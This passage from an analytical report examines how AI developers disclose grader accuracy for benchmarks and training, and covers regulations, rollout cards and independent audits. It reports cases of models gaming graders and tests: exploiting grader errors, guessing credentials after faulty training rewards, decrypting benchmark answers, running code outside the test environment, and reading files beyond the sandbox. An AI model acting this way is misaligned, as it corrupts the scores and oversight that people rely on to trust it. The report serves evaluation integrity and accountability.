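| Judge model, its settings and its full prompt | Whether the judge is related to the agent, and what evidence it saw |
| Rubric, weights and pass mark | What counted as success |
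| False-pass and false-fail rates, with the size and source of the labelled sample | How far the score may be from the true rate |
| Agreement between the experts who labelled the sample | Whether the standard is reliable |
| Share of attempts that reached the grader | Whether crashes counted as failures or disappeared |
| Excluded tasks and re-graded attempts, with reasons | Whether the developer's choices raised the score |
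| Cheating found, and how the developer searched for it | How many passes the agent did not earn |
| A random sample of transcripts with their verdicts | Whether the other entries are believable |

Some of these items can change a score more than a new model does. Masters and colleagues re-scored saved results from MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, and got a pass rate of 34.2% under one definition of success and 13.3% under another. On τ-bench, scoring the same work with a different grader reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

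A pass mark can also leave readers unsure what a figure means. Anthropic's 43% for test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2 is the share of transcripts that a judge scored 6 or higher on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores from 2 to 5 cover weak evidence and cases where awareness had no link to the model's actions, so the 43% doesn't show how often the model noticed the test and carried on as usual. cheema complains that confusing wording and incomplete results make the prevalence of awareness surprisingly unclear. Reporting the number of transcripts at each score would take one line and address much of that complaint.

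To check the grading used in training, outsiders need three more facts. The first is how much of the reward came from each kind of grader. The best measure is probably the share of training attempts that each kind graded, because a share of the total reward depends on the scale each grader uses. If automated checks graded 90% of the attempts, the main worry is weak tests, whereas persuasive but false reports are a bigger worry if language models graded most of them.

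The second thing to disclose is how the developer checked the graders, before training and as the model changed. This should include what the software does when a grader crashes. According to Masters and colleagues, a training library called Verifiers gives a reward of zero when the grading code hits an error, while another, TRL, treats a missing grade as a missing value. If the grader crashes on a successful attempt, recording a zero has the same effect on training as a false fail.

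The third disclosure is whether the grader that supplied the training reward also scores the published evaluations. During training, a model has many thousands of chances to learn what the grader wrongly accepts. If the same grader then produces the published score, any errors the model learned to exploit will inflate that score. Using a different judge model with the same rubric only partly solves this, because the model may also have learned to exploit gaps in the rubric.

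### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, discloses a fair amount about how individual benchmarks were graded but less about how often the graders were wrong.

| Benchmark | Grader | What Anthropic discloses | What the benchmark's description omits |
|---|---|---|---|
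| CritPT-Corrected, physics problems | Claude Opus 4.8, with known solutions | Experts corrected 31 of the 71 problem statements | The judge's error rates |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Blocked websites, and a rule that retrieved answers count as wrong | The judge's error rates and the number of re-graded answers |
| DRACO, research reports | Claude Opus 4.6, with expert rubrics | The source of the prompt, five grading runs per report, and a change of judge | The new judge's agreement with experts |
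| ProgramBench, rebuilding programs | Hidden tests | 34 of 200 tasks excluded, and the time limit removed | Scores on the excluded tasks |
| DeepSWE, software tasks | Hidden tests | Some valid solutions failed | How many failed, and whether any wrong ones passed |

DRACO has the most complete description of the five. It originally used Gemini 3 Pro as the main judge, but Anthropic switched to Opus 4.6 because Gemini 3 Pro is no longer available. Anthropic warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the original ones, because the choice of judge can move DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points, though it tends to preserve the order of the systems. Without that warning, a reader could easily mistake the effect of a new judge for progress. The switch also shows why it is useful to keep the graded reports, since a new judge can still grade them after the old judge is retired and nobody can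 repeat its grading.

The ProgramBench exclusions look reasonable. Anthropic removed tasks on which the original program passed less than 90% of the hidden tests, a sign that the tests were unreliable. It also reports how many tasks it removed, so readers can work out how much the exclusions could have changed the score. Fable 5.1 scored 87.6% on the remaining 166 tasks. Its score over all 200 would be about 73% if it failed every excluded task completely and about 90% if it got full marks on them.

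The note on DeepSWE is less balanced. Anthropic reviewed failing transcripts and found that the tests had rejected some solutions that were valid or more rigorous than required. The note mentions no similar review of passing transcripts, so readers learn only about grading errors that lowered the score.

All three judges in the table are Claude models grading another Claude model. This is a small concern for the physics problems, where the judge compares an answer with a known solution. It is more serious for DRACO, whose rubrics include the quality of a report's presentation. Anthropic tests its models for this bias by telling them that Claude wrote a transcript. Mythos 5.1 graded slightly more leniently when told this, the first model to do so since Opus 4.7. This implies that Opus 4.8 passed the test, but not that Opus 4.6 did, because it is older than Opus 4.7. The test also cannot detect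 a preference for Claude's style, which could affect grades even when the judge isn't told who wrote the report. An easy check would be to have a judge from another company grade a sample of the DRACO reports.

Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1 scored 81.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, about two months after OpenAI estimated that some 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The short description of the result doesn't mention that estimate. If the estimate is right, Fable 5.1 must have passed at least 82 broken tasks on average.

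Anthropic's summary of training covers the data sources and the aims of the later stages but doesn't mention any graders. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the next version's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful differences in that part. Anthropic does discuss grading problems elsewhere in the 5.1 card. Some training tasks in which the model operated a computer accidentally rewarded it for guessing passwords or other credentials, and it began to do the same in tasks it had not trained on. Anthropic then audited all its computer-use tasks and removed the faulty ones from future training runs.

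Anthropic also monitored how often the model reasoned about a grader that its instructions had not mentioned. The model did so in most of the long coding attempts at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate did not rise much afterwards. Anthropic believes most of these cases involved no attempt to exploit the grader. Claude Opus 4.8 judged each full transcript against a description of the behaviour. An outsider would still need that judge's error rates to know how much to trust the trend.

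Anthropic partly answers the question of shared graders by stating that, except where it notes otherwise, its alignment tests do not use the tooling, prompts or detailed scenarios it uses in training. That statement doesn't cover the capability benchmarks in the table.

OpenAI addressed the same question six days after releasing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when it updated the card to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. It also explained how one test, which tempts the model to cheat on difficult ExploitGym problems, relates to training and to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI added that seeing no failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. A dated list of changes is good practice because a reader who copied a claim from the first version can see that it has changed.

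The same document has separate sections on models reasoning about how they will be graded, in tests and in training. OpenAI also includes alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety organisation. The section on data and training is only about a page long, which leaves little room to describe the reward.

Some of OpenAI's best evidence about graders appears outside its system cards. For GDPval, it published how often the automated grader agreed with professionals and how often the professionals agreed with one another. For the SWE-Bench Pro audit, it described how engineers assessed each task independently before seeing the automated analysis. In 74% of cases, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the fault categories that the AI-assisted review assigned. These figures are public, but a reader of a system card has to know they exist to look them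 up.

Google's figures on the penalty that leaked into a model's written reasoning show the effect of a grading mistake, but they come from small runs separate from any released model, so nobody can use them to correct a published Gemini score.

### What laws and standards ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring evidence about grading. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce since August 2026. Developers who sign the safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose systemic risks. The report must describe how they scored the relevant evaluations and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, such as full transcripts. The AI Office can ask for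 more.

Five transcripts help a regulator understand a test, but they are far too few to measure a grader's error rate. Even if the grader judged all five correctly, up to 52% of its verdicts overall could be wrong, by the same calculation that gave 3.6% for 100 correct runs. The upper limit is about 7% after 50 correct verdicts and 1.2% after 300. The office's right to request more samples is therefore the more valuable part of this measure. The public sees less than the office does. Developers need to publish only a summary of the report, and only where one is necessary, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information.

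California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. When these larger developers release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about such risks, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law does not specify how to grade an evaluation or require developers to report error rates. It has little bearing on ordinary coding scores unless a developer uses them in a risk assessment.

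The California law lets developers remove trade secrets and information that threatens public safety from what they publish, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years. This is a sensible model for grading too. If a developer says it has withheld a rubric and explains why, an auditor at least knows what to ask for.

The remaining documents are voluntary. In January 2026, NIST issued draft guidance on choosing and running automated benchmarks and reporting the results. NIST encourages evaluators to estimate uncertainty and share the details readers need to interpret a score. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is more specific about graders. Under STREAM, developers should name the grading model and any changes they made to it, describe the grading process and rubric, and explain how they validated the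 automatic grader. When people do the grading, developers should report how well they agreed. The first version covers only chemical and biological risks, but developers could apply these grading recommendations unchanged to a coding or office benchmark.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is for people who build benchmarks. Its reporting items include open grading software, measures against leaked answers, confidence intervals, the results of a do-nothing agent, and an estimate of how much any remaining faults affect the scores. All ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed fell short on reporting. For a model-based grader, "documented or experimental evidence" of accuracy is enough to satisfy the checklist, so a benchmark builder could perhaps cite an older study of the same grader. Such a study would be weak evidence for a new type of task, since the same model can grade accurately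 with one rubric and poorly with another.

The proposal by Masters and colleagues differs from these lists because it starts with the attempts instead of the score. Their "rollout card" contains the records of all the attempts behind a result, including failures, cancelled runs, timings and files. It also lists each rule used to compute the score from those records, with its version where available. A separate list, the drops manifest, states which parts of the records each rule left out. For instance, if a success rate uses only the final answers, the manifest shows that it leaves out the time each action took, so a reader who cares about speed knows to check the full records.

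A package of this kind lets other people ask questions that the original researchers didn't. Masters and colleagues re-examined public records from GAP, a project on the safe use of tools, and found that the agent had made forbidden tool calls in 20.6% of the responses that GAP had certified as safe. The format also lets a developer keep material confidential by redacting records, restricting access to them or publishing only a description, as long as the card states what is missing and why.

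Rollout cards would have settled several questions about the benchmarks in Anthropic's table, such as how many answers Anthropic re-graded. They would not show a judge's error rates unless someone had also labelled some attempts. They also depend on accurate records. As Liu points out, a record can be wrong, and HAL's records contained actions by the grader that looked like the agent's.

### What HAL's open records made possible

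HAL stores 380 encrypted archives of its runs on a public website and publishes a script that decrypts them with a fixed passphrase. The encryption is presumably meant to keep benchmark text out of automatically collected training data. Liu decrypted 138 archives for three benchmarks, plus others for a cost analysis, and replayed the agents' saved actions in the original environment. The work took a few days and needed no calls to a language model.

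Before grading anything new, Liu tested his replay by rerunning the grader at the point where each conversation had ended. The rerun reproduced the stored score for all 1,951 attempts that HAL had graded, which made it much more likely that the missing grades he then found were HAL's error and not his own.

An outsider with only the published figures could not have found any of the errors that Liu reported, because the wrong figures were all believable. HAL's own staff also analyzed the records. They found benchmark tasks among the worked examples given to a third kind of agent, and withdrew its results.

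Liu concludes from this that other leaderboards should print, next to each score, the share of attempts that reached the grader. Readers would have noticed the problem at once if an entry had read "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%". Liu also concludes that leaderboards should state the version of the grading software and task data used for each score, and list the verdicts that changed in each re-grade.

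He also recommends adding a machine-readable file of known errors to the archive. HAL's warnings are on its web pages, so someone who downloaded the records earlier may not see them. By early November, the developers of τ-bench had not replied to his report of the underlying fault.

Releasing all records and code does not guarantee that anyone will check them. HAL had released both, yet it took a volunteer to find the errors. Rerunning the code would have reproduced the same wrong scores.

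### Reasons for secrecy and partial remedies

When Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to review a draft of the alignment part of the 5.1 system card, it listed reasons for leaving things out. The company did not want to disclose "competitively sensitive information", draw undue attention to ways of misusing the model, or publish claims it had not substantiated. All three reasons can apply to grading, and benchmark developers have another, because publishing the answers spoils a test.

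The concern about spoiled tests is well founded. Models have recalled fixes from SWE-bench Verified, and one decrypted the answers to BrowseComp. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic had to block websites that discuss the questions and restrict the tool for opening web pages. In internal testing, a model with an unrestricted tool could send its own code through public websites and run it outside the test environment. These problems justify withholding tasks and answers, but a developer can still publish error rates. It can report that its judge wrongly passed 9 of 150 failed attempts without revealing a single question. It can also release tasks when it retires them, so that outsiders can check how carefully it wrote them. Retired tasks are weaker evidence about a new version of the test with stricter or longer tasks, as FrontierCode's changes show.

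Publishing a judge's prompt may make the judge easier to game. A developer could train a model to satisfy that prompt, or the prompt could end up in training data by accident. But secrecy offers limited protection, because a model can learn a grader's weaknesses from the rewards alone, as the experiments with planted bonuses showed. A reasonable compromise is to name the judge model and report its error rates immediately, and to publish the prompt once a new one has replaced it. Benchmarks whose prompts are already public, such as DRACO, gain nothing from the delay.

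Trade secrets are a better argument for withholding the details of training. A collection of training tasks can cost millions of dollars at the prices that Barber and Denain report, and knowing the mix of rewards could help a competitor. But a developer could give rough figures, stating for example that automated checks graded between 60% and 80% of its agent training attempts, that language models graded most of the rest, and that people labelled a sample of attempts from the end of training. Outsiders would then know which kinds of error to worry about, and competitors would learn little.

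In some fields, the strongest reason for secrecy is dangerous content. The rubric for a test on biological weapons may amount to instructions, as may the transcript of a successful attempt. In such cases, the developer can either let a few outsiders it trusts with the material check the grading or have no outside check.

Agreements with other companies can also prevent disclosure. Mythos 5 wrote that the alignment assessment was accurate but covered two observations from outside partners only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed the partners' approval to describe the observations, and considered both less worrying than the incident it had reported. Developers could avoid some of these gaps by agreeing with partners in advance on what each side may publish.

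The model that reviewed the draft had access to many of Anthropic's internal discussions, which no outside reader has, and it found omissions. But Anthropic built the model, wrote its instructions and chose what it could see, so the model's approval cannot replace an outside audit.

A more convincing arrangement would give an independent auditor a random sample of graded attempts under a confidentiality agreement. The developer must not choose the sample, so it could number all the attempts and publish a digital fingerprint of the complete set, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file. The auditor would then draw random numbers and receive the matching attempts, along with the task, the grader's evidence and the saved final environment for each. Afterwards the auditor would publish the two error rates and their uncertainty, but none of the content.

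Such an audit would cost little compared with a modern benchmark run. Labelling 150 passes and 150 failures would be enough to detect a seriously faulty grader, but not to settle a difference of one or two points between models. The auditor could also run a second grader on all the attempts and have people examine the disagreements. Outsiders don't need access to the model to re-grade its attempts, so they can do this after release without delaying the launch.

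Outsiders currently get access to the model more often than to the records behind the developer's own scores. For example, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes its tests for biological risks before OpenAI released the model. SecureBio received access on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. An early version, with the separate safety filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request.

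The test improved the model, and SecureBio published its findings within three weeks of the final report. But the test used SecureBio's benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI's graders were accurate. Outside testing can still reveal what a developer's own tests miss. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught its recent cybersecurity incidents and a case in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its test environment.

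Independent runs of a public benchmark are the easiest outside check to arrange. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic measured 52.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 42.0% for Claude Fable 5, while the public leaderboard gives 51.8% and 44.5%. The close match makes a serious fault in Anthropic's set-up unlikely, but it does not show that the tests are sound, because both sets of runs used the same tasks. peralice gave Fable 5.2 a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task with known exploitable flaws, after raising the target score to make an honest solution harder. The model did an unusual amount of its work outside the part of the program that the test measured. A flaw like that would raise both the developer's score and the leaderboard's, and someone would have to read the transcripts to notice it.
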